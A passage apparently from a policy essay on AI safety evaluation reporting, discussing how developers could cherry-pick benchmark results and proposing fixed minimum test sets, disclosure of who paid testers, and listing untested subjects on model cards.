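A developer can also mislead readers by running several reasonable benchmarks with many wordings of each request, then publishing only the best result. Vladimirova and colleagues warn that researchers can also favour their own system by accident, by choosing a method that happens to suit it. In the specimen, a developer that reported only the results for requests made on someone else's behalf could truthfully claim that rewording raised the failure rate by just one point.

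A fixed minimum set of tests would prevent this. If every card had to cover the same five families, a developer couldn't drop the one where its model did worst. FAR.AI and MLCommons have both run fixed sets on several companies' models. MLCommons didn't rely on developers to volunteer their models, and gave them 14 days' notice. They could keep their results out only if the model's licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did. MLCommons may have less freedom with closed models, because some companies' terms forbid adversarial testing.

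Developers will prepare for a fixed set of tests, and the set can't include every deployer's restriction. A reasonable compromise would be a common minimum set plus some private tests chosen by an outsider. Developers could also report their own results under a separate heading.

Outside testers only partly solve the problem if the developer selects and pays them, because a firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The specimen therefore states who paid and who chose the requests, the kind of information that Staufer and colleagues almost never found. Under their scoring rule, a report would get full marks on review if it stated that there was none and explained why. Developers could disclose untested subjects in the same way. If a card listed "fiction: not tested", the bank would know to start its own testing with fiction.
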